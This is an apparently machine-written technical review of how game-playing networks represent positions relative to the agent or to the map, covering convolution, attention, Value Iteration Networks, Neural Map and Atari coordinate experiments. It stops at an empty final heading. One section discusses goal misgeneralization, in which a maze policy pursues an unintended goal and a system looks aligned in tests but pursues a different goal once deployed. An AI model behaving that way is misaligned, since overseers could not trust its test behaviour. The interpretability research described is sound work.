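# Agent-Centered and Map-Level Representations in Game-Playing Neural Networks

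## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network that plays a game needs some internal record of where things are, such as the walls, the enemies, its own character, and the object that earns points. That record can use different frames of reference. An agent-centered representation gives positions relative to the character the network controls. A map-level representation gives positions on the level or board, so the positions of other things stay the same when only the character moves. Psychologists call these two kinds of representation egocentric and allocentric. Researchers want to know which kind a network uses, and at what stage of its computation, largely because they want to find the network's goal in its internal activity, read it, and sometimes change it.

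Suppose a mouse is at column 2, row 3 of a maze, and a piece of cheese is at column 6, row 5, counting from the bottom-left corner. A network that steers the mouse could store the cheese's position as a map-level entry, "column 6, row 5", or as an agent-centered entry, "four right, two up". If the mouse steps one column to the right, the map-level entry stays the same and the agent-centered entry becomes "three right, two up". If the whole maze shifts one column to the right, with the mouse and cheese in it, the map-level entry becomes "column 7, row 5" and the agent-centered entry does not change.

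### Frames that shift, frames that turn, and sides of a board

In its simplest form, the agent-centered code is the object's position minus the character's. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with the Atari game Asterix, in which the hero runs along horizontal platforms and collects objects. If the hero is at column 0 of row 1 and a cauldron is at column 5, the cauldron is five columns to the right. If the hero is at column 4 of row 3 and the cauldron is at column 9, the cauldron is still five columns to the right, although every map coordinate has changed. They call the reference object the anchor, and it doesn't have to be the character. In simulated table football, where the network moves eleven figures at once, they measured positions from the ball.

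The subtraction removes the character's own map position, although a network can recover it by using fixed objects such as walls as landmarks. It keeps all relations among the other objects, because the difference between two agent-centered positions is the displacement from one object to the other. In the other direction, a network that holds map positions for both the mouse and the cheese can compute the agent-centered code with one subtraction. The two codes are therefore easy to convert into each other, which makes them harder to tell apart by decoding alone.

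Some agent-centered frames also turn with the character. Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, treat the two operations separately: translation moves the picture so that the character sits in the middle, and rotation turns the picture so that the character always faces up. They also point out that "agent-centric" does not mean first-person, since a view from above with the character in the middle qualifies. Derstroff and colleagues write both operations in one formula,

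Δ = R(−φ) · (x − a),

where x is the object's position, a the character's, φ the character's heading, and R(−φ) a rotation that undoes the heading. For a mouse that faces right, the cheese in the example is four ahead and two to the left. For a mouse that faces up, it is two ahead and four to the right. Where heading has no meaning, as in the Atari games they used, the rotation drops out and only the shift remains.

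Board games need a third term because the player has no single character whose position could serve as the origin. A side-relative representation keeps the squares of the board fixed, as a map-level one does, but labels the pieces "mine" or "yours" for the player to move instead of by color. A black disc in Othello is then "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. Networks trained on Othello turned out to use this kind of representation.

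### Networks and the tools for looking inside them

A policy network takes an observation, often a picture of the game, and returns a probability for each action. Most of the networks here were trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network plays a game that gives rewards and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to reward more probable.

The network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between observation and action. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, and its activations form a stack of two-dimensional grids called channels. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a maze network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, this network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 cells, or 32,768 activations.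 The cells keep the layout of the picture, so activity in the upper right of a channel generally reflects something in the upper right of the maze. A residual block is a small group of layers whose output the network adds to the block's input, so earlier information can pass through unchanged.

Translation equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the activations by the same amount. Convolution has this property, except at the image's edges and in layers that reduce the resolution.

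Transformers work on a list of tokens instead of a grid. A token is one item of input turned into a vector. In a language model it is a fragment of text, in an Othello network it can be a move, and in the work of Derstroff and colleagues it is a game object with its type, position and velocity. Each token can draw on information from the others through an operation called attention.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the column of the cheese, from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers intervene on the activations. In activation patching, which Mini and colleagues call resampling, they run the network on maze B, save some of its activations, and insert them while the network processes maze A. If the mouse in maze A then behaves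 as the contents of maze B would predict, those activations influence its behavior. Researchers can also intervene with a steering vector, which is the difference between two sets of activations, by adding it to or subtracting it from the activations in a later run. In this literature, a world model is an internal representation of the environment's state or dynamics, whether a policy learned it incidentally or someone trained it as a separate network.

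### Observation, activations and action

The term "egocentric" can describe an agent's input, its internal activations or its output, and the same agent can be egocentric in one of these but not in another.

The observation frame is the frame of the picture the network receives, which may be a fixed view of the whole level or a camera view that follows the character. The frame of the action output is the frame in which the game interprets the network's choice. In the maze game, the mouse moves up, down, left or right on the screen. In CaveFlyer, a game with a small starship, the ship rotates and then travels forward or backward along its own axis, so the same command moves it in different directions depending on its heading. When the observation and action frames differ, the network's choice has to be translated from one to the other. Ye and colleagues give the example of a character that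 faces right in the game. Their rotation turns the picture so that the character faces up, and if the network then chooses "up", the program has to pass "right" to the game.

Neither frame determines what happens in between. In early tests on a simplified Zelda game, Ye and colleagues always placed the key and the door to the left of the start during training and to the right in the test. The trained agents won almost no test levels, and their play showed that they had memorized going left. This continued even after the researchers centered, cropped and rotated the view, which should have removed any sign of where left was. The network had inferred its orientation in the level from the rotation of the character's own pixels, so even an agent-centered view allowed behavior tied to the map. The researchers then replaced the character with a plain square.

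Each move is a step from the mouse's current position, so a network that stores the cheese as a place on the map must combine that place with the mouse's position before it can output "right". The same network can use a map-level representation in its middle layers and an agent-centered one near the end, so a finding about one layer does not show which kind the other layers use.

### Which games can separate the two hypotheses

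When the camera follows the character, an object's screen position equals its level position minus the character's level position, plus a constant for the middle of the screen. A map of the screen is therefore already agent-centered, and a channel that lights up wherever the coin appears fits both hypotheses equally well. With a fixed view, the same channel would be map-level, because the coin's screen position doesn't change as the character moves. Under a moving camera, a network with memory could in principle build a true map by adding up the character's steps, and that map would stay fixed while the picture scrolled. A network that sees one frame at a time has no record of those steps.

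The distinction matters most for Procgen, a suite of 16 games from OpenAI in which a program generates a new layout for each level. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the suite. Every game produces a 64 × 64 pixel image, and the paper's standard network has no memory and receives only the current frame. According to the paper's appendix, CaveFlyer and Jumper always hide part of the level. Maze, Heist, Miner and Dodgeball hide part of it only in special memory variants, which crop the image to a small patch around the character. *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same cropping for these four games.

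The code's `center_agent` option sets whether the view is centered on the agent or shows the full level. Its documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*, lists centering as the default and warns that users override it at their own risk. The default alone does not determine the view in each game. The online post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports that the game used for the maze network shows the whole maze at once. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports a partial view for Ninja and Climber, and the modified CoinRun in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) keeps the character in the center of the picture.

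| Procgen game | Task | View outside the memory variants |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | A mouse looks for cheese | Whole level |
| Heist | Collect colored keys, open matching locks, reach a gem | Whole level |
| Miner | Dig for diamonds under falling boulders, then exit | Whole level |
| Dodgeball | Hit enemies with balls without touching a wall | Whole level |
| CoinRun | Run and jump to a coin at the far right | Centered on the character (modified version) |
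| Ninja, Climber | Jump between platforms to a mushroom, or to stars | Part of the level |
| CaveFlyer | Fly through caves to a friendly ship | Part of the level |
| Jumper | Find a carrot in an open world | Part of the level, plus a compass |

Jumper is a special case because its on-screen compass displays the direction and distance to the carrot. The picture itself therefore contains an agent-centered code for the goal, and a probe that recovers the carrot's direction may be reading little more than the compass. Maze and Heist, which have fixed views, are much better places to look for a difference.

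Atari games, from the home console of the late 1970s and 1980s, are a long-standing test for reinforcement learning. In many of them, including Pong and Freeway, the screen stays still while the player moves. In Sokoban, a warehouse worker pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. Chess has a board of the same size and six kinds of piece. Grid mazes are layouts of cells and walls, which researchers present to networks as pictures or text.

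### An early statement of the question

In 2023, before the results were public, TurnTrout invited LessWrong forum readers to forecast what the team had found inside the maze network, in a post titled *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. According to the post, during training the mouse always started in the bottom-left corner of the maze, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, and reaching it earned a reward of 10. Mazes ranged from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, with wall filling the rest of the image. Among other things, TurnTrout asked readers for the probability that linear probes about halfway through the network would recover the cheese's Cartesian coordinates with more than 70 percent accuracy.

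One commenter answered 60 percent and could not decide which code the network would use: the cheese's position within the maze, its position relative to the mouse, or its absolute coordinates. Position within the maze differs from absolute coordinates because filler wall surrounds the smaller mazes. A 3 × 3 maze has 11 squares of wall on each side, so its top-right square is at column 14, row 14 of the picture, while the top-right square of a 25 × 25 maze is at column 25, row 25. The commenter expected convolution to matter because each point in a channel can represent things only relative to itself, but added that a probe can break that symmetry. A probe has a separate weight for every cell, so it can turn a bright spot in a channel into a pair of coordinates that the network never computes, and its success would not show which code the network uses.

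Other readers who answered the item gave between 60 and 80 percent, and some guessed at mechanisms. One proposed an agent-centered design in which each of a set of filters responds to a particular offset between the mouse and the usual cheese corner and pushes the mouse in that direction. Another expected signals to spread through the corridors from both the cheese and the mouse, much like diffusion, alongside a learned habit of heading for the top-right corner first.

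### Why the frame matters for finding a goal

The maze network was a good subject to study because it shows goal misgeneralization, which means that in new situations it competently pursues a goal that training was not meant to instill. During training, the cheese was in the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese is placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes fetches it and sometimes goes to that corner instead. Mini and colleagues argue that a system can look well aligned in tests and still pursue an unintended goal once deployed, and that knowing its internal goals would help predict when this will happen.

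The frame determines what to search for. Averaging activations over many runs with the cheese in one square and the mouse in various places preserves a map-level code for the cheese but blurs an agent-centered one. The frame also determines which mazes to compare in a patching experiment. Mini and colleagues, who found eleven channels that track the cheese, compared mazes with the cheese in the same square against mazes with the cheese in different squares. For an agent-centered code, the matched mazes would instead need the same offset between mouse and cheese.

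The two kinds of code also differ in how they can be edited. With a map-level code, an experimenter can send the mouse to a new square by writing a false cheese into one place and leaving it there for the whole episode. The same fixed edit to an agent-centered code would keep the target "four right, two up" from the mouse however far it had traveled, so the mouse would never arrive. The experimenter would have to recompute the edit after every step.

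The frame also affects what the goal is. If the reward is always up and to the right of the start during training, a network may learn to seek a place or to move in a direction, and its training scores may not show which. Starting the character on the far side of that place would distinguish the two, because a network that seeks the place would turn back, while one that learned the direction would keep going.

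## What convolution and attention allow in principle

Neither convolution nor attention restricts a network to one frame of reference, but both make some codes easier to compute than others. Practical details, such as the handling of image borders, also give networks information about absolute position that the operations alone do not provide.

### Convolution on a small grid

A convolutional layer places a filter of weights ψ over each cell of its input, multiplies the weights with the values underneath, and adds up the products. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) writes the output at cell x as

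[f ⋆ ψ](x) = Σ_y f(x + y) ψ(y),

where f is the input and y runs over the cells that the filter covers, counted from its center. If the input shifts by t, its value at x becomes f(x − t), and the output at x becomes Σ_y f(x − t + y) ψ(y). That is the old output at x − t, so the output has shifted by t as well, which is what translation equivariance means.

For example, a 7 × 7 grid might have the mouse at column 2, row 3 and the cheese at column 6, row 5. The input has two channels, one with a 1 at the mouse's cell and one with a 1 at the cheese's cell. The simplest "goal here" filter has a single weight of 1 at its center, on the cheese channel, and outputs a map with a single 1 at column 6, row 5. This output is a map-level code. It doesn't depend on the mouse's position, so it cannot by itself give the cheese's offset from the mouse.

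To detect the offset between the mouse and the cheese, a filter must cover both. For example, a filter can have a weight of 1 on the mouse channel at its center and another on the cheese channel four cells to the right and two up. If the layer then subtracts 1 from the sum and sets negative results to zero, the output is 1 at the mouse's cell when the cheese is at that offset, and 0 everywhere else. Once the mouse steps to the right, this filter outputs only zeros, and the filter for "three right, two up" responds instead. Each filter must be large enough for its offset, here nine columns by five rows, and a complete set for this grid would need 169 filters. A network can manage with far fewer, because a single filter with weights on all the cells above and to the right of its center detects "cheese somewhere up and to the right", which is enough to choose a move in an open room.

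The same stack of channels can therefore hold both codes. The position of an active cell gives a place on the map, and its channel can give an offset. Both codes are compatible with equivariance because, when the whole scene shifts, the same channel is active at a shifted cell.

Networks usually stack small filters instead of using large ones. With 3 × 3 filters, a signal travels one cell per layer. In the example, it takes four layers to get from the cheese to the mouse's cell, but a cell halfway between them can respond to both after two. Layers that reduce the resolution let signals travel farther per layer. The Impala network, a standard design for Procgen, has 15 convolutional layers in three groups, each of which halves the resolution. If all its filters are 3 × 3, a cell at the end of the second group responds to a window about 60 pixels wide in the 64-pixel image, and by the end of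 the third group every cell's window covers the whole image. The middle layers can therefore contain offsets for many pairs of positions, though not for objects in opposite corners.

The offset from the agent to the cheese isn't enough to solve a maze, because the path to a cheese on the right may begin with a step to the left. To find the path, a signal has to spread cell by cell along the corridors and stop at the walls.

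### How absolute position gets in

A filter centered on an edge cell extends beyond the image, and most networks fill the missing cells with zeros. This zero padding reveals position. For example, a filter that copies the value of each cell's right-hand neighbor shifts a bright pixel one cell to the left. In a row of five cells, a pixel in cell 5 moves to cell 4, but a pixel in cell 1 is lost. If the pixel has value 1 and all other cells are 0, the maximum of the output is 0 when the pixel starts in cell 1 and 1 when it starts in any other cell.

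Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) found that a network with one convolutional layer and a global maximum could perfectly distinguish an image patch in the top left from the same patch in the bottom right (*On Translation Invariance in CNNs*). They then added black borders of increasing width to test how far from the image edge networks could still do this. The image classifier ResNet-18 could still tell the two locations apart 128 pixels from the border, while a network whose cells each respond to only a 33 × 33 pixel area failed far from the edge.

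Their next experiment resembles the problem of a network learning the wrong goal. The task was to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one, which depends only on relative position. In the training images, however, pairs with red on the left were near the top, and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom. One test set kept these positions, and the other swapped them.

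| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same places | Accuracy, swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding (opposite edges join) | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wide zero padding (every weight passes over every pixel) | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With ordinary zero padding, the network had mostly learned "top or bottom" instead of "left or right", and its score on familiar placements did not show this.

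In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether existing classifiers trained on ordinary photographs encode position. They froze the classifiers and trained a small readout layer to reproduce a picture that brightens steadily from one side to the other, which is possible only if each cell's activations carry its horizontal position. The rank correlation between the readout and the true picture was 0.93 for ResNet-152 and 0.74 for VGG16, compared with 0.01 for a readout applied directly to the photographs. In VGG16, the correlation rose from 0.10 in the first group of layers to 0.66 in the fifth. Removing the padding lowered VGG16's overall correlation from 0.74 to 0.38, but some of that drop may come from damage to the network, because its weights had been trained with padding and were not retrained without it.

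In a larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) concluded that networks without padding do not encode position. This need not contradict the first row of the table, because the two experiments measured different things. Without padding, each cell applies the same function to its own window, so no cell encodes its own position. However, the filters still pass over pixels near the edge fewer times, and if they miss an object, the output of a global maximum can hint at where it is.

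Later work confirms that borders provide information about position. According to *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), the number of zeros in a pixel's neighborhood distinguishes the interior of an image from its edges and corners. *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024) notes that large filters encode relative positions and also encode absolute position through padding.

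Reducing the resolution breaks equivariance in another way. A layer with stride s computes an output only at every s-th cell, so it is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of s, as *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* proves. Impala halves the resolution three times, which gives a total stride of 8 pixels. In a 64-pixel image of a 25 × 25 maze, each square is about 2.6 pixels wide, so moving the cheese by one square doesn't simply shift the activations. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this distortion, called aliasing, to the regular layers of most convolutional networks. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) finds that networks remain periodically sensitive to position even when a global average follows the last convolution.

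The largest source of information about absolute position in game-playing networks is the step after the convolutions. Impala's last grid has 32 channels of 8 × 8 cells. The network flattens these into a list of 2,048 numbers and passes them to a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every cell of every channel. A goal in the upper right therefore affects this layer through entirely different weights than a goal in the lower left. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Impoola* that the layer holds about 84 percent of the network's 626,256 parameters.

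Trumpp and colleagues replaced Impala's flattening step with a global average, which leaves one number per channel. On unseen Procgen levels, their largest version scored 17 percent higher than Impala with 35 percent fewer parameters, and the gains were largest in games without an agent-centered view. A plausible reason is that averaging discards which cell was bright, so the network has to encode the goal's direction in its channels beforehand. With a centered view, a flattened layer can already read the goal's offset from the bright cell, but with a fixed view it has to learn the right move for many combinations of agent and goal positions. Trumpp and colleagues also suspect that lower sensitivity to position contributes, but they suggest the more even spread of weights as another possible cause.

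A convolutional network can have position information and still struggle to convert between coordinates and pixels. *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution* (Liu, Lehman and colleagues, 2018) trained networks to light up the pixel at a given pair of coordinates in a 64 × 64 image. After more than an hour of training, the best convolutional network reached 86 percent accuracy on held-out positions, even though they were surrounded by training examples. When a whole quadrant was missing from training, accuracy there was close to zero. The reverse task, turning a lit pixel into coordinates, was also difficult. The paper's remedy, CoordConv, adds two input channels that contain each cell's column and row number. With it, a network with 7,500 parameters learned the first task perfectly in 10 to 20 seconds.

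In Atari games, adding such a layer to agents trained with A2C, a standard algorithm, improved results in six of nine games, made little difference in two and slightly worsened one. Liu and colleagues noticed no immediate difference with another algorithm, Ape-X. A convolutional policy may therefore not need explicit coordinates, and researchers looking for its goal should check for high activations at particular positions in a channel as well as for numbers that represent columns and rows.

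### Attention and positional encodings

In a transformer, each token i computes a score for every token j and collects information from the others in proportion to the exponentials of those scores. A general form of the score is

a_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + b_ij,

where the query q_i and the key k_j are vectors computed from the two tokens' contents, d is their length, and b_ij is an optional term for position. Without any positional information, attention treats the tokens as an unordered set. *Translution* (2025) contrasts this with convolution, which has separate weights for every offset, while self-attention applies the same three weight matrices at every position.

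On a board or in a grid maze, the natural choice is one token per square. The designer can then add a learned vector c_i to each square's token before attention. This absolute position embedding gives each token a map-level label. *Translution* notes that the label becomes part of the features, so the network may struggle to recognize an object that has moved.

Alternatively, the designer can make b_ij depend only on the displacement between the squares. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the version for boards, in which two pairs of squares share a value if their horizontal and vertical displacements match. An 8 × 8 board has 4,096 ordered pairs of squares but only 225 displacements. *Scaling Up Your Kernels* notes that a table of these values amounts to a 15 × 15 convolution filter, which is large enough to connect any two squares.

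Relative terms let the agent's token retrieve whatever lies at a given offset. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) proves that for any offset there is a relative encoding that puts all of a token's attention on the token at that offset. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. If one head is set to "four right, two up", the mouse's token at column 2, row 3 retrieves the contents of column 6, row 5. If those contents are "cheese", the offset is known from which head retrieved them, just as it was known from the channel in the convolutional example. Each head covers one offset in this construction, so imitating a 3 × 3 filter takes nine heads. *ConViT* (2021) uses the same correspondence to initialize attention layers as convolutions.

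With absolute position embeddings, the mouse's token can instead attend to the cheese by content, anywhere on the board, and receive its position label. A later layer can subtract one token's label from the other's if the labels represent columns and rows in a suitable form. The mouse's token would then hold a map-level code for the goal first and an agent-centered one afterward. If position entered only through relative terms in the attention scores, a search by content would find the cheese but would not provide its position.

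A third option is to compute the positional term from the whole chess position, as *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) does. A compressed summary of the board mixes a set of learned templates into a full 64 × 64 table for each head, so a head can favor squares a rook's move away only in positions where that matters. This outperformed both absolute and relative encodings in playing strength and in solving chess puzzles. The network also turns the board to the perspective of the player to move, which makes the input side-relative before any learning happens. *Chessformer* criticizes an earlier design that numbered the squares in one long line and weakened attention with distance along it. That design treats opposite corners as maximally far apart, although a bishop can travel between them in one move.

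### Value Iteration Networks

Some designers have built the frame into the architecture. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, started from value iteration, a classical planning algorithm that computes how much future reward is available from each state:

Q_n(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_n(s′), V_{n+1}(s) = max_a Q_n(s, a).

R is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. On a grid, where each move leads to a neighboring cell, the sum is a 3 × 3 convolution over a map of values. Each action has its own channel, and the maximum runs over those channels.

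In a corridor of five cells with a reward of 1 at cell 5 and γ = 0.9, the first pass gives cell 5 a value of 1, the second gives cell 4 a value of 0.9, and the third gives cell 3 a value of 0.81. Values spread one cell per pass, so the researchers used more passes on larger grids. After a fourth pass, an agent at cell 3 needs to compare only the values of its neighbors, 0.9 on the right and 0.73 on the left.

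The values form a map-level code. The network receives the agent's position as an input and uses it at the end, to read the Q values at the agent's square and pass them to a small policy layer. Researchers later found a readout at the agent's square in a Sokoban network that had no such module built in. For a task with continuous movement, Tamar and colleagues had the network instead read a 5 × 5 patch of values around the agent, an agent-centered crop of a map-level plan.

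On new 28 × 28 grids with random obstacles, the network reached the goal in 97 percent of trials, compared with 74 percent for an ordinary convolutional network and 77 percent for one whose first filter spanned the entire image. On 8 × 8 grids, all three succeeded in more than 97 percent of trials. A map can therefore matter much more in large levels than in small ones. Reusing the same weights on every pass also helped. With separate weights for each pass, success on 16 × 16 grids fell from 99.3 to 95.6 percent.

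The design assumes that movement has the same effect everywhere. In *Value Propagation Networks* (2018), the convolution's transition probabilities depend only on the displacement between cells, so walls have to be represented in the reward map, where the trained network assigned them negative values. The design also requires a known agent position. For Sokoban played from pixels, *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) had to replace the lookup at that position with a learned mask over the grid. Large mazes pose another difficulty, since a 100 × 100 maze can take thousands of planning steps. To address this, *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave the internal model more capacity and extended the planning module to 5,000 layers.

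### The Neural Map

Value Iteration Networks receive a complete map. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings has to assemble a map from memory, and the designer has to choose whether that memory is centered on the agent or fixed to the environment. *Neural Map* (Parisotto and Salakhutdinov, 2017) describes both options.

In the main version, the memory is a grid of feature vectors that corresponds to the level. At each step the network writes a new vector at the agent's current coordinates and leaves the other cells unchanged. It reads the memory with a convolutional network and with content-based attention. Each entry records what the network computed while the agent stood at that place, so information about a distant tower is stored in the cell from which the agent saw it, and the tower's own cell may be empty.

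One test used mazes where a colored marker near the start indicates which of two goals is correct. The best version of Neural Map found the correct goal in 96 percent of held-out mazes, compared with 83 percent for a network that stored its last 32 observations and 57 percent for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. In mazes based on the video game Doom, a combination of LSTM and Neural Map succeeded in 67 percent of episodes on unseen maps, compared with 52 percent for the LSTM alone.

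This version needs an outside source for the agent's coordinates, which Parisotto and Salakhutdinov call a major disadvantage. Their agent-centered version needs only the agent's movement. The agent always occupies the central cell, and when it moves one cell right, the network shifts the whole memory one cell left. New entries go in the center, and entries shifted past the edge are lost. An error in the measured movement would also misplace everything stored so far. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov gave equations for the agent-centered version but no experiments, so their results don't show which version works better.

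### A theorem about general agents

People built maps into the designs above. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture. They define a world model as an approximation of P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A representation of the current state alone, such as a network's encoding of a board position, doesn't meet this definition.

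The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The rules don't change over time, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent observes the state completely. The agent itself is a deterministic policy that receives a goal as part of its input. Goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the key, then the door", and alternatives between sequences. For each of them, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then for n > 1 the policy determines an estimate P̂ with

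|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability one half, an agent that is optimal on sequences of 51 subgoals determines the probability to within 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the error bound rises to 0.14. In a deterministic maze, where every transition probability is 0 or 1, the bound is zero.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. The agent's first choice reveals which alternative is more likely to succeed, and enough such choices reveal the transition probabilities. A second theorem shows that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must achieve with its next action, its policy gives no information about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model was accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

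Later papers have revised the conditions for this result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to both of those settings. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no suboptimal agent can meet a uniform standard across all goals, and shows how competence at a subset of goals certifies the agent's world model for particular transitions.

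The theorem does not apply to many game-playing networks. The network that steers the mouse, for example, takes no goal as input, so nobody can offer it the choices that the proof requires. Even where the theorem applies, it does not determine the frame of reference. If a state lists the mouse's position, it can give the cheese's position as a place on the map or as an offset from the mouse without changing the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues also recover the model from the policy, not from the activations, so two networks that always choose the same actions would yield the same model even if one used a map internally and the other used offsets.

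## Experiments that change the frame of the input

The most direct test of whether the frame of reference matters is to train the same learner twice, once on map-level positions and once on agent-centered ones. Derstroff and colleagues did this in 13 Atari games, simulated table football and a game of tag. Most of their networks received lists of object coordinates instead of pixels. Earlier researchers made similar comparisons with small grids and with pictures, and the better frame depended on the task and on how the agent moved.

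### Object coordinates in Atari

For each Atari game, a program reads every object's type and position from the game's memory and computes its velocity from the change in position since the previous step. In the map-level condition, the network receives these numbers unchanged. In the agent-centered condition, the program first subtracts the anchor's position and undoes its heading, as the opening section described, and it treats velocities the same way:

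Δv = R(−φ) · (v − u),

where v is the object's velocity, u the anchor's, and R(−φ) the rotation that undoes the heading. In Atari, the anchor is the player's character and only the subtractions remain. If the character runs right at two pixels per step past a motionless cauldron, the cauldron's relative velocity is two pixels per step to the left.

Shifting the whole scene leaves these differences unchanged, so the network receives the same numbers and its action probabilities cannot change.

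Derstroff and colleagues trained a transformer and a multilayer perceptron on each of the two inputs. The transformer receives a token for each object, while the perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers, receives all the objects in one long list. The two versions of each network have the same architecture and training settings. A convolutional network that receives the screen's pixels provides a further baseline. All five agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 13 games, with 40 million frames and five random seeds per game.

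The table gives human-normalized scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. Each is an average over the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of extreme ones. The last two columns show how much of its score each agent lost, without further training, in altered versions of the games and when the game content shifted on the screen. Each of these tests covered ten of the games.

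| Network | Input | Score | Loss in altered games | Loss after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Map-level coordinates | 0.54 | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer | Agent-centered coordinates | 1.10 | 4% | about 1% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Map-level coordinates | 0.62 | 62% | 44% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Agent-centered coordinates | 0.77 | 7% | 5% |
| Convolutional network | Pixels | 0.69 | 7% | 88% |

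The agent-centered transformer had a higher mean score than the map-level version in 11 of the 13 games, but a few games account for much of the difference between its gain and the perceptron's. In Asterix, switching to agent-centered coordinates raised the transformer's mean score from about 10,800 to 213,500 but barely changed the perceptron's. In Pong, the transformer's score fell from 18 to 13, perhaps because the game is harder without absolute positions. The pixel network had a higher mean score than the agent-centered transformer in eight games, though sometimes only slightly. The averages are therefore evidence about the two ways of writing coordinates, but they don't show that coordinates are generally better than pixels.

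### What the altered games test

The altered games come from a collection called HackAtari, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) used to test trained agents. One version of Pong hides the opponent, one of Freeway stops all the cars, and one of Breakout adds gravity. The paper found that agents' scores often drop sharply even when a change makes the game easier, and attributed this to shortcuts, which are cues that happened to predict the right move during training.

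Shortcuts probably explain part of the 30 percent loss too. A network might, for example, have learned to follow the opponent's paddle in Pong instead of the ball. When the opponent disappeared, the map-level transformer's score fell from 18 to −20, close to the worst possible, although nothing had moved to a new part of the screen. The agent-centered transformer and the pixel network played about as well as before. In Freeway, stopping the cars reduced the map-level transformer's score from 31 to 8 and the map-level perceptron's from 31 to 0, while the other three agents kept their scores of 32. Agent-centered inputs seem to have made such shortcuts rarer or less harmful, but these tests don't show that the failing networks had tied their responses to places on the map.

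The shift test is a more direct test of position. The agent-centered networks were certain to succeed because they received the same input as before, so their small losses reflect only chance variation between episodes. The failures of the other three agents are the informative results.

Derstroff and colleagues also shuffled the order of the objects in the list. This made no difference to either transformer, but both perceptrons' scores fell by between 85 and 93 percent. An agent-centered input therefore removes the dependence on position but not other arbitrary dependencies, such as dependence on the order of the list.

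### Which anchor to subtract

Derstroff and colleagues built a game called Tag to test the choice of anchor. The player steers around a square arena with five distractors and two fixed landmarks, trying to catch a fleeing target. Objects in Tag have headings, so the conversion also rotates the scene. The velocities account for the player's own turning, so even a landmark appears to move when the player does.

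The transformer made 22.4 catches in 500 steps with coordinates centered on the player, compared with 1.8 with map-level coordinates. The perceptron made 21.6 and 5.6, respectively. The transformer's result also held when the number of distractors varied from zero to ten instead of staying at five.

The researchers then trained the transformer with other anchors. It made 20.7 catches with the target as the anchor, 1.4 with a landmark and 0.7 with a distractor. Subtracting a landmark's position protects the input against shifts of the whole scene just as well as subtracting the player's, but the resulting code is still map-level because the landmark never moves during play. The landmark anchor brought no improvement, so protection against shifts cannot explain the higher scores in Tag. The network benefited from receiving the displacement between player and target directly, which the target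 anchor also provides, with the sign reversed.

The most lopsided result was in table football, where the transformer with the ball as its anchor conceded only 73 of 50,000 goals to its map-level counterpart. It conceded 330 to a perceptron, but that comparison is less direct because the perceptron received rod positions instead of a list of objects.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the anchor by hand and assumed perfect detection of objects. A network that plays from pixels must itself find the objects, identify which one it controls, and relate their positions. The results show how useful an agent-centered code would be to such a network, but not whether the network learns one.

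### Grids and pictures, 2019 to 2020

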